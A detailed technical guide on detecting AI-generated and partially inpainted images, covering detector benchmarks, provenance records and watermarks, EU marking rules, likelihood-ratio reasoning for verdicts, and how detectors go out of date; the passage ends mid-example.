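A detector trained on matched pairs can still use the wrong clue when only part of a picture is generated. Inpainting, which repaints one area, often leaves autoencoder traces across the whole picture. In February 2026, *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* tested whether detectors recognise the new content or only these traces.

The researchers built 30,000 sets of three images: a photograph, an ordinary inpainted version, and an "exchanged" version with the same generated content but the photograph's original pixels everywhere else. A detector that recognised the new content would do equally well on both edited versions.

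| Detector | Accuracy, ordinary edit (%) | Accuracy, exchanged version (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Low-level detector for diffusion images | 94.2 | 55.4 |
| DDA, trained on matched pairs | 97.6 | 58.4 |
| B-Free | 97.4 | 81.1 |
| First commercial service | 91.4 | 54.8 |
| Second commercial service | 92.6 | 55.5 |

B-Free performed best, probably because its training set includes edited images with the original background restored. But its accuracy was only 56% on images where the edited area covered a fifth of the picture or less, and these made up about three quarters of the test images.

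Further tests with the low-level detector traced the cause to the autoencoder. The detector flagged 1% of untouched photographs but 91% of photographs that had only passed through the autoencoder. It flagged 88% of images when the researchers kept the altered background but restored the original content in the edited area, and 11% when they placed generated content on an original background.

The generated areas contained usable evidence. When given only the edited area, this detector was about 75% accurate for both versions. A detector based on CLIP was about 87% accurate in the same test, compared with 66% on whole pictures with ordinary edits. An analyst who suspects a particular area should therefore also test it separately, although a very small crop may contain too little evidence.

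Despite these results, traces across the whole picture are still a legitimate clue for detecting fully generated images. But if a picture may only have been edited, the analyst should report that the file shows signs of processing by a generator, not that the scene is invented.

A low score cannot rule out a small generated addition. Some editing programs preserve the original pixels outside the selected area, so an edited picture can score low even if nobody tried to avoid detection. People do not detect these edits reliably either, as 153 participants identified 63.8% of the ordinary edits and 56.2% of the exchanged versions.

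Training on both ordinary edits and exchanged versions helps somewhat. One network trained on an equal mixture reached 88.8% accuracy on ordinary edits and 69.4% on exchanged versions, but only 58.6% on exchanged versions from an editing model absent from its training data. *DinoLizer* instead tries to separate the traces of the autoencoder from those of diffusion in order to locate the repainted area.

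### Preparing for ordinary processing

Most pictures that reach an analyst have been resized, cropped or compressed, so developers randomly alter a detector's training images to prepare it. Pellegrini and colleagues compared strong random changes and one JPEG compression with milder, more realistic changes and up to three compressions in a row, which imitate repeated sharing. The average AUC on the next generators was 90.1 with strong changes and one compression, 92.3 with mild changes and one compression, and 93.3 with mild changes and up to three compressions.

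Training on more altered versions of each image also helps. With the stronger set of changes, the average AUC rose from 81.7 with one version to 90.1 with four and 93.7 with sixteen. Training for longer on four versions gave almost the same benefit.

Researchers disagree about whether to shrink the whole picture to the size the network expects or to cut pieces from it at full resolution. B-Free uses large crops because shrinking removes fine traces. Pellegrini and colleagues found shrinking more reliable across their four networks, but their test images had already been through simulated online sharing, so they probably had less fine detail to lose. An office that receives both original files and social media copies should try both methods.

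Altered training images do not by themselves force a detector to give the same answer before and after processing. *Degradation-Consistent Paired Training for Robust AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) therefore adds a penalty for inconsistency between a clean image and its degraded copy. The team that came third in a 2026 competition used a similar formula:

L = L_class + 0.5 L_prob + 0.25 L_feat

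The first term is the usual loss for wrong answers. The second grows when the detector assigns different probabilities to the clean and distorted versions, and the third grows when their features differ.

*NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Robust AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest recent test of this problem, a competition with 108,750 real images and 185,750 generated images from 42 generators. The organisers made prompts from the photographs and matched the real and generated images in size and JPEG quality. The training set covered 20 open generators, while most of the strongest open models and the closed services appeared only in later stages.

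They distorted half of the test images, real and generated alike, with one to five changes in a row. Across all stages they used 36 kinds of change, from blur and noise to compression by neural networks. Twenty teams submitted valid final entries. The table gives the AUC of five of them on the hidden test set:

| Team | Final rank | Undistorted images | Distorted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MICV | 1 | 99.7 | 97.1 |
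| Ant International | 2 | 99.7 | 97.1 |
| TeleAI-TeleGuard | 3 | 98.1 | 92.9 |
| INTSIG | 4 | 99.0 | 91.7 |
| Shallow Real | 9 | 99.5 | 83.7 |

Shallow Real came third on undistorted images but last among the nine listed teams on distorted ones, a weakness that testing only on undistorted images would not have shown.

Both leading teams adapted DINOv3, trained with many kinds of distortion and added their own training images. MICV used output from Qwen-Image, GPT-Image and Nano Banana Pro, although the organisers had reserved Qwen-Image and a version of Nano Banana for the later stages. The winning scores are therefore better evidence of what broad, current training data can achieve than of how well detectors handle unfamiliar generators.

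Detection takes considerable computing power. Ant International's system processes 2.21 images per second on one data-centre graphics processor, or about 191,000 a day. A platform with a million uploads a day would need six such processors, while a fact-checking office could manage with one.

For pictures from the web, the evidence favours a lightly adapted DINOv3 encoder trained on matched pairs and realistic distortions. A low-level detector is a useful second check on original files, especially for images from a generator whose traces are already in the catalogue.

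### A test protocol

A detector with a good average score can still fail badly on one kind of change, so the analyst should test one kind at a time. The review *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, September 2026) collects results for three kinds of change. The first two columns below come from one benchmark. The third comes from another and covers only generated images that were recaptured, for example by photographing a screen.

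| Detector | New generators: accuracy (%) | New subject areas: accuracy (%) | Recaptured generated images: share detected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNNSpot (standard image network) | 66.8 | 50.4 | 43.1 |
| UnivFD (linear probe on CLIP) | 77.2 | 71.2 | 36.2 |
| SAFE (low-level traces) | 88.4 | 58.6 | 2.3 |

SAFE was the best of the three on new generators and by far the worst on recaptured images. AIDE, which combines CLIP with low-level traces, scored 90.8% on new generators but only 67.0% on new subject areas. A detector that handles one kind of change well may therefore fail on another, so each kind needs its own test.

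**New generators.** To test a detector on new generators, the analyst leaves a whole family out of the training set, such as Stable Diffusion XL and all its derivatives, and tests on that family. Leaving out only one model would make the test too easy, because its close relatives would still be in the training set. In a second version, the analyst trains the detector on older generators and tests it on the newest. If the office downloads a finished detector, it should check which generators the developers used.

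An office that trained its detector on images of floods and fires can test it on portraits, military vehicles and street scenes. The test set must include both photographs and generated images of these new subjects.

**Compression and resizing.** The collection already holds degraded copies of the real and generated images. The analyst adds copies that have gone through more steps, such as being shrunk, saved as a JPEG, cropped and saved again.

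Software can only imitate the effects of taking a screenshot or re-photographing an image, so the analyst should make some examples by hand. These should include screenshots of both generated images and real photographs, taken on a phone and a computer. The analyst should also photograph both kinds of image on a screen and in print, using at least two cameras. In results collected by Jia and colleagues, a texture-based detector called GramNet caught 79.5% of recaptured generated images, but this figure alone does not show whether it also flagged most recaptured real photographs.

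The set of partial edits includes photographs that have only passed through an autoencoder, ordinary inpainted pictures, and edits on an original background. The analyst reports results by the size of the edited area.

The detector's overall grade should be its worst result among the conditions that the office expects to meet:

R = max R_e,

where R_e is the error rate under condition e. Suppose a detector is right on 97% of original files, 95% of compressed copies, 93% of screenshots and 60% of re-photographed screens. Its average accuracy is 86%, but an analyst who receives a photograph of a screen should expect 60%.

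The choice of score also affects how good a detector looks. Roy and colleagues report a best detection score of 0.833 in the competition on the MS COCOAI collection, compared with 0.801 for a simple frequency-based network. These scores are weighted F1, which gives the larger class more influence, and five of every six images in the collection are generated. If the test set has the same mix, a program that labelled every image as generated would score 0.758. The analyst should therefore report the true and false positive rates for each condition.

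Anyone who deliberately removes a generator's traces can defeat detectors of both kinds, even those that cope well with ordinary processing.

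## Reaching a verdict on a suspect image

A detector's score is only one piece of evidence about a picture. An earlier copy or a provider's watermark can sometimes settle a case within minutes, so the analyst looks for those first:

1. Secure the best available copy, because every later test works better on it.
2. Search for earlier copies, which may show where the picture came from.
3. Read any signed provenance record and check for watermarks. These can name a provider directly.
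4. Run the detector and, if it flags the image, the attribution network. This takes seconds but gives only a probability.
5. Inspect the picture by eye, which takes longer and depends more on the inspector.
6. Weigh all the evidence together.
7. Report the finding and how certain it is.

### The copy and its history

The analyst saves the file exactly as it arrived, notes where and when it appeared, and computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The analyst can also ask the person who posted the picture for the original, because a screenshot loses the metadata, and cropping and compression can weaken a watermark.

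A reverse image search then looks for earlier copies on the web. If one appeared in 2015, no current text-to-image model made the picture, and someone may have given an old photograph a new caption. If the earlier copy differs in only one corner, the analyst has probably found the original that someone edited. Finding no earlier copies proves little, since a new photograph has none either.

The analyst should open the matching pages rather than rely on an automatic summary. Full Fact's *Google Lens’s AI overviews shared misleading information about images* describes several cases in which such summaries failed to distinguish real footage from scenes in the military game Arma 3.

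### Signed records and watermarks

Some generators, cameras and editing programs attach a provenance record that follows the open standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). The software records how the file was made, adds a hash of the image and signs the record with a private key. A checking program verifies the signature and computes the hash again. If the signature is valid and the hashes match, the signer vouched for this exact file. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), stresses that this does not make the content true, because the reader still has to trust the signer.

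A watermark is part of the pixels, so it can survive when the metadata is gone, but it carries less information. In July 2026, fact-checkers at Snopes found Google's SynthID watermark in a widely shared picture of US senator Mitch McConnell in a hospital bed, according to eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake* (2026). The watermark was still readable after people had taken screenshots of the picture and posted them on several platforms.

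| Result | Reasonable conclusion | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Intact C2PA record from a generator's provider | The provider's software made or edited this file | How much of the picture is generated |
| Intact C2PA record from a camera | The signer states that a camera took the picture | Whether the camera was secure, and whether it photographed a real scene or a screen |
| Broken C2PA record | The file or its record changed after signing | Whether someone tampered with it or only resized it |
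| No C2PA record | Almost nothing | Whether the file ever had one |
| Watermark found | A tool that adds this watermark processed the picture | How much the tool changed |
| No watermark found | The provider is a somewhat less likely source | Whether editing destroyed the watermark, or the model never added one |

An accurate record can still mislead people. Campus Technology's *No Foolproof Method Exists for Detecting AI-Generated Media* (2026) describes an attack from the Microsoft report. Someone makes a small change to a genuine photograph with a generative fill tool, then attaches a correct record of AI involvement. Viewers may then dismiss the whole photograph. Young and colleagues recommend that verification sites show where the edits are and, if possible, a thumbnail of the original.

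The Microsoft team modelled 60 combinations of provenance records, watermarks and stored summaries of known images. The Decoder reports that only 20 gave a high-confidence result, and that each required either an intact C2PA record or a watermark that links to one in external storage. A watermark without such a record is strong evidence, but not enough for a high-confidence result.

A missing watermark is much weaker evidence than a detected one. Reuters tested Meta's checking tool on 40 pictures from Meta's own generator, Muse Image. The tool recognised all the originals but missed 55% of them after Reuters cropped them to between a third and a half of their size, according to GDN Online. The European Broadcasting Union reports in an overview for fact-checkers (EBU 2026) that Google's check failed on a photograph of a screen showing a Google-made image.

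Chatbots add their own errors. In January, The Intercept (2026) repeatedly asked Google's Gemini about a picture from the White House. Gemini first answered that Google's tools had altered it, and later that Google's AI had not made it. Schenk (2026), in *Warning*, found that if a user uploaded a second file to the same chat, Gemini repeated the result for the first, which produced similar contradictions. Google announced a fix on 16 July 2026. A standalone checker is safer, and the analyst should save each result.

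### Who marks images, and what EU law requires

Several large providers now mark their images and offer a public checker:

| Provider | Marks | Where to check |
|---|---|---|
| Google | SynthID | SynthID Detector, Gemini, Search, Chrome |
| OpenAI | C2PA record and SynthID | OpenAI's verification tool, SynthID Detector |
| Meta | Content Seal, its own watermark | Meta's preview tool |
| ByteDance (TikTok, CapCut, Dreamina) | C2PA record and an invisible watermark | TikTok's preview tool |
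| NVIDIA, Kakao | SynthID | SynthID Detector |

According to Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID*, the company is opening its SynthID Detector to everyone, and the tool will soon cover Apple too.

Whether an OpenAI image has a SynthID watermark depends on its date and model. OpenAI began adding SynthID to images only in May 2026 (OpenAI, *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem*, 2026), so a ChatGPT image from 2025 that has lost its metadata has no watermark either. OpenAI also doesn't add SynthID to images that developers make with GPT Image 1 and 1.5 through its API, because it plans to retire those models.

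Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act has required providers of generative systems to mark their output in a machine-readable form. Providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026). It is too early to tell how many providers comply.

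The duty also applies to providers outside the EU if people in the EU use their output, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. But Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act — Commission Confirms Transparency Code of Practice as Adequate* (2026) explains that images generated before 2 August need no mark. Output that stays within closed industrial or business systems with suitable safeguards doesn't need one either.

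The voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to comply. It generally calls for two layers of marking on images, a signed record and an invisible watermark. Signatories must also offer a checker, free to fact-checkers, researchers and authorities, that reports which kind of signal it found. On request, the checker must supply a signed result with the file's hash and the time of the check, which an analyst can keep as evidence. It must not keep a copy of the image, but an office with secret material may still prefer software that runs on its own computers.

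The European Commission (2026) lists Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Black Forest Labs, the maker of FLUX, among the signatories. For now, an analyst has to try each provider's checker in turn. By 2 February 2027, signatories must offer a way to find the right checker directly.

Someone who wants to deceive can still use an older model, a provider that ignores the law, or an open model with marking switched off, so methods for detecting a generator's unintended traces are still necessary. The code makes these methods optional because they "were not deemed mature enough" to meet the Act's quality requirements.

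### What a detector's flag is worth

Suppose a platform checks 10,000 images, of which 2% are generated. With a lenient threshold, its detector has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 5%. With a strict threshold, the rates are 60% and 0.5%.

| Threshold | Generated images flagged | Real images flagged | Chance that a flag is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 160 of 200 | 490 of 9,800 | 160/650, or 25% |
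| Strict | 120 of 200 | 49 of 9,800 | 120/169, or 71% |

The lenient threshold flags more real images than generated ones, because generated images are rare. The strict threshold misses 40 more generated images but raises only a tenth as many false alarms.

Odds give the same answer and make it easier to add further evidence. Before the test, the odds that an image is generated are 200 to 9,800, or 1/49. The likelihood ratio measures how much more often a result occurs with generated images than with real ones:

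LR = P(result | generated) / P(result | real)

odds after the test = odds before the test × LR

For the lenient threshold, LR is 0.80/0.05 = 16, so the odds become 16/49, or 0.33. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives a probability of 25%. For the strict threshold, LR is 0.60/0.005 = 120, so the odds become 120/49 and the probability is 71%.

The starting odds depend on where the picture came from. In a queue of images that readers have reported as suspicious, perhaps 20% are generated. The odds then start at 1/4, and a lenient flag raises them to 4, a probability of 80%. An office can estimate the starting share from its own solved cases. The detector's rates must also come from tests on similar files.

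The same method applies to a missing watermark. In the Reuters test, Meta's tool found no watermark in 55% of the cropped Muse Image pictures. If the tool never finds one in pictures from other sources, a negative result on a similarly cropped picture has an LR of 0.55, which lowers the odds that Muse Image made the picture by only 45%.

### Why two detectors may be no better than one

Multiplying likelihood ratios is correct only if each new ratio takes account of the evidence already used:

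odds after both tests = odds before × LR(A) × LR(B, given A)

Suppose a second detector has the same lenient rates as the first and also flags the picture. If the two detectors' mistakes were unrelated, the combined ratio would be 16 × 16 = 256, and the odds that the picture is generated would be 256/49, or an 84% chance.

Detectors trained on the same images tend to learn the same shortcuts and fail on the same photographs. Suppose the first detector flags 160 generated images and 490 real photographs, and the second also flags 152 of those generated images and 392 of those photographs. Of the 544 images that both flag, 28% are generated, barely more than the 25% among all the images the first detector flagged.

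An office can measure how much a second detector adds by running both on the same test images and counting how often they agree, separately for generated and real images. It should choose its detectors before looking at their results. If an analyst tried five detectors with independent errors and a 5% false positive rate each, 23% of real photographs would be flagged by at least one of them.

Different kinds of evidence can also share a cause, such as heavy compression. A watermark, or a failed shadow test on a sharp copy, adds more support because compression is unlikely to produce either. People who know a detector has flagged a picture may look harder for errors, so a colleague who has not seen the score should do the visual inspection.

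### A threshold for sorting and one for accusing

When a detector only selects pictures for review, a false alarm wastes a few minutes of a reviewer's time. At five minutes per picture, reviewing the 650 pictures flagged at the lenient setting takes about 54 hours, and reviewing the 169 flagged at the strict setting takes about 14. Reviewers find 40 more generated images in the extra 40 hours, so the platform has to decide whether catching one more is worth an hour of work.

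A public accusation needs much stronger evidence. Let B be the benefit of exposing a generated image and H the harm of calling a real one fake. If p is the probability that the image is generated, accusing does more good than harm on average only if

pB > (1 − p)H, which means p > H/(H + B).

If the harm is 99 times the benefit, p must exceed 99%, or odds of 99 to 1. Starting from odds of 1/49, this requires a total likelihood ratio of 99 × 49 = 4,851. The strict flag has a likelihood ratio of 120, so other evidence must raise the odds by another factor of about 40.

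A still stricter threshold is unlikely to solve this. Even if the detector kept its 60% true positive rate, its false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.012%. To confirm that rate at 95% confidence, the office would need to test about 24,000 real photographs with no false alarms. In practice, a detector score alone is not enough to justify publicly calling a picture fake.

### Real evidence that a detector called fake

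During the 2026 war with Iran, Israel's prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu posted a video of himself in a café to counter false claims that an Iranian missile had killed or maimed him. Social media users ran it through Hive, a commercial detector, and presented the result, a 96.9% probability that the video was AI-generated, as proof that he was dead. Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2026) report in *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users* that comparisons with other pictures and videos of the café confirmed that the video was real. They suspect that a filter or light edit had blurred the background and misled the detector.

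The same problem occurs with photographs. Blachez and colleagues ran 15 authentic photographs related to the war through five commercial detectors, and 10 of the 75 verdicts were wrong. ScamAI flagged six of the photographs, ZeroGPT three and AI or Not one. Hive and Sightengine flagged none, but with only 15 photographs, their actual false positive rates could still be as high as 18%.

The results were much worse after the team used AI tools to lightly edit the same photographs, improving the lighting and blurring unimportant parts of the background. Individual detectors classified between 27% and 93% of the edited versions as AI-generated. These verdicts are defensible if "AI-generated" includes any processing by a generator, but a reader will probably take them to mean that the pictured event never happened.

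Calling a real photograph fake can discredit the photographer and help those responsible for what it shows to deny it. It can also add to people's general doubt about photographs. Poynter gives the example of a photograph of Nicolás Maduro on Truth Social that was hard to believe because of earlier AI-manipulated posts.

### Wording the finding

Many forensic scientists report how strongly the evidence supports one explanation over another, and leave the final probability to whoever knows the rest of the case. An analyst can likewise report that a result is about 16 times as common among generated images as among real photographs. That statement holds whatever the starting odds, whereas "25% likely to be generated" holds only for one particular mix of generated and real images.

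A public finding also has to be easy to understand:

| Evidence | Suitable wording | Wording to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's C2PA record or watermark | "An OpenAI tool probably processed this image. We do not know how much it changed." | "ChatGPT invented this scene." |
| A detector's flag and nothing else | None in public; internally, "needs further checks" | "AI detector confirms fake" |
| Several kinds of evidence, no provider's mark | "This image is probably generated", followed by the reasons | "97% fake" |
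| Conflicting evidence | "We could not establish whether this image is real." | "Probably real" |
| No sign of generation | "We found no evidence that this image is generated." | "This image is authentic." |

Young and colleagues similarly recommend that public checking tools consider showing only high-confidence results, while letting forensic investigators see the weaker ones. OpenAI's *Content provenance*, the guide to its checking service, warns against using a result to infer the prompt, the account or the person behind an image.

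In an invented example, a reader has reported the picture of the flooded bridge, so the odds that it was generated start at 1/4. There is no earlier copy, C2PA record or watermark, which barely changes the odds. The detector flags the picture at the strict threshold, which raises the odds to 30, a probability of 97%. The lines through the shadows also fail to meet. In the office's own tests, this happened with 10% of generated images and 2% of real photographs, and the ratio was the same among images the detector had flagged. The LR is therefore 5, which raises the odds to 150, or 99.3%.

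The office could then publish: "This image is very probably generated. The shadows are inconsistent with a single sun, and a detector that rarely flags real photographs flagged it. We found no original and no provider's mark, and we do not know who made it."

The internal record also contains the file's hash, the starting odds, the thresholds, the inspector's notes, the version of each tool, and the date of the check. If the photographer later produces the original, colleagues can use this record to find which step failed. The office should then publish the correction as prominently as the accusation.

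## How quickly the signs and the detectors go out of date

A detector's true and false positive rates are measured on particular generators and may not hold once people switch to newer ones. An inspector's list of visible errors has the same problem. But the files, subjects or photographs usually change between tests too, so a fall in accuracy doesn't by itself show that generators have improved.

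### People

Few studies have tested people in the same way over several years. *Can consumers distinguish real and AI images?*, from the market-research firm Conjointly, describes three small surveys. Respondents recognised 56% of the generated images in June 2023, 48% in October 2024 and 52% in September 2025. The last survey showed 301 US adults six real images and six from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. The results suggest that recognition was already close to guessing in 2023, but they don't show a trend, because with so few pictures, replacing one easy image with a hard one could move the average by several points.

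Other studies, such as those by Kamali and colleagues and Pavão, cannot fill the gap, because each used its own images and participants.

A generator's age is also a poor guide to how well its pictures deceive people. PetaPixel's *A Little Over 50% of People Can Recognize AI Images* (2025) reports that players of the Microsoft quiz that Roca and colleagues analysed misjudged 38% of all images but 55% of those from GANs, the older design. The researchers think a model's training data, not its architecture, determines how its pictures look.

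### Detectors on real posts

Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026), in *The Synthetic Media Shift*, tested detectors on pictures that had circulated on X. Their dataset, CONVEX, pairs posts with their Community Notes, the corrections that X users attach to misleading posts. It has 66,135 pairs for images and 86,131 for videos.

The researchers labelled every pair with a keyword search and with the language model Gemma 3, and ran Gemma 3 again for another vote when the two labels differed. Of the image posts, 60.2% were miscaptioned (a genuine picture with a false context), 23.3% edited and 16.3% generated. When the researchers checked a sample by hand, they agreed with 91% of the "generated" labels and 92% of the "miscaptioned" ones. The shares cover only posts that attracted a note and were still online, but they support searching for an earlier copy of a picture before running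 a detector. However, generated images were on average 1.56 times as common among the most viral posts as among all the image posts.

For the detection test, the researchers took 10,866 generated images from 2023 to 2025 and the same number of miscaptioned ones from each year. They tested three specialised detectors and three general-purpose language models that accept images, without retraining any of them. The table gives the share of generated images that four of these systems caught:

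| System | Early 2023 (%) | Late 2025 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| RINE (features from the middle layers of CLIP) | 74.7 | 39.3 |
| B-Free | 70.7 | 41.7 |
| Gemma 3 | 82.2 | 62.2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 61.1 | 45.7 |

These are true positive rates, not accuracies. False positive rates stayed roughly level but were high, at 30.5% for RINE and 27.8% for B-Free over the whole period.

RINE's accuracy fell from 74.2% in early 2023 to 54.0% in late 2025. If each half-year had equal numbers of real and generated images, its false positive rate rose from about 26% to 31%, and the likelihood ratio of a flag therefore fell from about 2.8 to 1.3. For a picture with a 20% chance of being generated before the test (odds of 1/4), a flag from RINE would have raised that chance to 41% in early 2023, but only to 24% in late 2025.

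Chrysidis and colleagues attribute the decline to newer generators. This is plausible, but the dataset doesn't record which generator made each image, so they could not compare old and new generators within the same half-year. Fewer than 10% of the notes on generated images named an AI tool, and some of those cited a chatbot's opinion of the picture rather than naming the tool that made it.

Several other changes could have contributed. People increasingly use generators to alter photographs, and B-Free often misses small edits. Pictures may have gone through more screenshots and compression before someone wrote a note. Contributors may also have moved on from obvious fakes to subtler ones. The researchers also acknowledge that the language models may have been trained on some of the older pictures.

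### Tests in order of release

*AI-GenBench* (Pellegrini, Cozzolino and colleagues, 2025) tests detectors on new generators in order of release. It divides 36 generators, from CycleGAN in March 2017 to FLUX.1 in August 2024, into nine consecutive groups of four. At each step, it trains a detector on all the groups released so far and tests it on the next one. The benchmark uses 5,000 images from each generator and gives every detector the same number of altered copies of the training images, so a team cannot win simply by using more computing power.

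Pellegrini and colleagues argue that related generators leave similar traces, so a regularly retrained detector can cope with most new generators. They expect it to struggle mainly when a very different design appears, as when diffusion models followed GANs, and only until it has trained on an example of that design. The comparison of training choices described earlier fits this view, because the average AUC on the next four generators was high. But the average can be high even if the detector did badly at one step, and the timeline ends before OpenAI and Google built image generators into their language models.

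Fontana, Diko and colleagues (2025) were much more pessimistic in *Revisiting Deepfake Detection*. They arranged six datasets of manipulated faces and generated images in chronological order, from 2018 to 2024, and simulated monthly updates of four small networks. They ran more than 600 simulations, covering eight ways of updating a detector without retraining it from scratch. Some detectors still performed well on the older datasets, with an average AUC of up to 0.915. On datasets not yet released, the average AUC was only 0.47 to 0.57, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

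The researchers also estimated how quickly a detector's ability to recognise future fakes fades. The best AUC on the next dataset was 0.594, or 0.094 above guessing. On average, the margin on the dataset after that was 0.54 times as large. If the margin keeps shrinking at this rate, three further steps give

AUC = 0.5 + 0.094 × 0.54³ ≈ 0.515.

From this they extrapolate that even the best strategy will do no better than guessing after three steps. The detectors were already close to guessing on the first new dataset. The steps also vary in length, from months to more than two years between datasets.

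Fontana and colleagues explain the result by proposing that each generator leaves a unique signature, so learning one doesn't help a detector recognise the next. Their data fit this poorly. The last two datasets both contain images from Stable Diffusion 1.4, yet no detector exceeded 0.594 on the newer one after training on the older, so other differences between the datasets must matter. Four of the six datasets consist of manipulated faces, some from videos, and moving from these to entirely generated scenes is a much bigger change than moving from one text-to-image model to the next. The networks were also small enough to run on phones, whereas the FOX detector, which uses a much larger encoder, did far better on generators it hadn't seen in training.

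### Old detectors on the newest generators

Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AIGI-26*, tested 26 recent generators, 14 from 2025 and 12 from 2026. They include GPT Image 2, Nano Banana 2 and HiDream-O1. The researchers matched 126,600 generated images with as many photographs on similar topics. They first ran 15 detectors as their developers had published them, then retrained these and one other on 12,660 of the images, half of them generated. That is only about 240 images from each generator. The table gives the accuracy of five detectors:

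| Detector | As published (%) | After retraining (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CNNSpot (2020) | 52.8 | 84.8 |
| UnivFD (2023) | 52.9 | 78.5 |
| SAFE (2025) | 50.0 | 57.9 |
| AIDE (2025) | 49.7 | 87.1 |
| LTD (2026) | 50.0 | 87.1 |

As published, AIDE and SAFE flagged at most 0.2% of the generated images. Changing the threshold would not have made the detectors reliable, because none had an average precision above 59.2%, and guessing gives about 50%.

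Retraining greatly improved most of the detectors, so the generated images differ from real ones in ways that a detector can use. It also shows that the detectors' training data was more out of date than their design. CNNSpot dates from 2020, but after retraining it came within about two points of AIDE and LTD. The team's own detector, MAFDNet, did best, with 88.5%.

Both sets of scores may exaggerate the change. The scores before retraining may be too low because the researchers saved every image as a JPEG, and Grommelt and colleagues found that this alone can make a published detector miss generated images. The scores after retraining may be too high because the researchers cropped and resized the photographs to fit eight standard formats, whereas the generators produced images in those formats directly. A retrained detector could therefore have learned to treat resizing as a sign of a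 photograph.

The results on other collections support this suspicion. MAFDNet's accuracy fell to 69.8% on DailyBench and 68.3% on Treasure-37. Its training data included images from three of DailyBench's seven generators (Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana 2), but it scored above its overall DailyBench accuracy on two generators it had not been trained on, FLUX.1 (74.0%) and Qwen-Image-2512 (81.6%). How a team prepares its images seems to matter at least as much here as whether the detector was trained on the generator's images.

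*A Benchmark Dataset for MLLM-Generated Image Detection* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana 2, with 726 generated images from each and an equal number of real ones. It reports that the accuracy of four recent detectors was 12 to 37 percentage points below their average on two older benchmarks. The 37-point fall looks like an error. In seven of the eight results, the overall accuracy equals the average over the collection's three types of content, but for the detector PGC on GPT Image 2, the average is 68.7% and the overall figure is 57.2%. If 68.7% is correct, the largest of the eight falls is about 26 points.

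Much of that gap may come from the choice and processing of the test images rather than from the generators. Only 216 of the 726 images from each generator show mainly natural scenes. The others are documents, receipts, web pages or mixtures of text and pictures, which are rare in the older benchmarks. The team also shrank every image to 320 by 320 pixels, compressed it again and blurred it slightly. PGC flagged 80.6% of the real photographs of natural scenes as generated. A better generator doesn't change how an existing detector classifies real photographs, so the processing is a more likely cause of those false alarms.

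### Why the decline is uneven

A detector's scores do not fall steadily from one version of a generator to the next. The table gives AUCs (out of 100) from the comparison Giakoumoglou and colleagues ran when they introduced FOX. Every detector received the same real photographs, so the differences within a row come from the generated images.

| Detector | Midjourney 5 | Midjourney 6.1 | Midjourney 7 | GPT Image 1.5 | GPT Image 2 | Nano Banana Pro |
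|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-Free | 99.9 | 96.2 | 92.7 | 66.8 | 73.1 | 96.7 |
| PatchCraft (texture in small patches) | 78.0 | 95.7 | 94.8 | 78.7 | 59.5 | 59.7 |
| SPAI (unusual spectra) | 97.4 | 80.4 | 83.7 | 78.0 | 63.7 | 60.8 |
| RINE | 75.7 | 67.7 | 63.7 | 42.7 | 29.4 | 33.5 |
| FOX | 99.8 | 99.0 | 96.6 | 94.9 | 90.7 | 97.3 |

B-Free gets worse with each version of Midjourney, while PatchCraft does much better on version 6.1 than on version 5. B-Free detects OpenAI's GPT Image 2 better than that model's predecessor, and it remains very good on Google's Nano Banana Pro. An office would conclude that B-Free is up to date if it tested only Google's model, or out of date if it tested only OpenAI's.

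RINE's AUC on GPT Image 2 is 29.4, well below the 50 expected from chance, so it usually rated those images as more real than the photographs. Reversing its scores would raise the AUC to 70.6, so the images still differed from the photographs in something RINE measures, but in the opposite direction from what it had learned. The difference may come from the files rather than the generator, so this evidence alone does not justify reversing a detector.

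Some of the decline after Midjourney 6.1 could be due to compression or resizing online. The images in the newest columns, for Midjourney 7, both OpenAI models and Nano Banana Pro, come from the held-out part of OpenFake, which its creators collected from the public web, while the older Midjourney images come from a different benchmark.

Ding and colleagues also found that MAFDNet's average precision after retraining varied widely among new generators, from 83.5% on ERNIE-Image to 99.9% on GPT Image 1.5. The generators that are hardest for old detectors are not necessarily the hardest after retraining. A catalogue should therefore record scores for each pair of detector and generator, with the date and the condition of the files.

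### Whether better generators must erase every trace

If a generator's images exactly matched the statistical distribution of real pictures, there would be nothing to detect. Developers train generators to imitate real pictures, so some people argue that detection must eventually fail. But an exact statistical match is a stricter requirement than looking real.

Let P_g(x) be the probability that a generator produces image x, and P_r(x) the probability that x turns up among real photographs. The total variation distance between the two distributions is

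TV = ½ Σ |P_g(x) − P_r(x)|.

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no image in common. Now suppose that a detector flags every image in some set A, and that it receives equal numbers of real and generated images. It is right about the generated images inside A and the real ones outside it, so

accuracy = ½ P_g(A) + ½ [1 − P_r(A)] = ½ + ½ [P_g(A) − P_r(A)].

The best choice of A contains every image that is more probable under the generator than among photographs. For that set, P_g(A) − P_r(A) equals TV, which gives

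best accuracy = ½ + TV/2.

No detector can beat this limit on single images. A small example has only three possible images:

| | Dog | Beach | Sunset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of photographs | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Share of generated images | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

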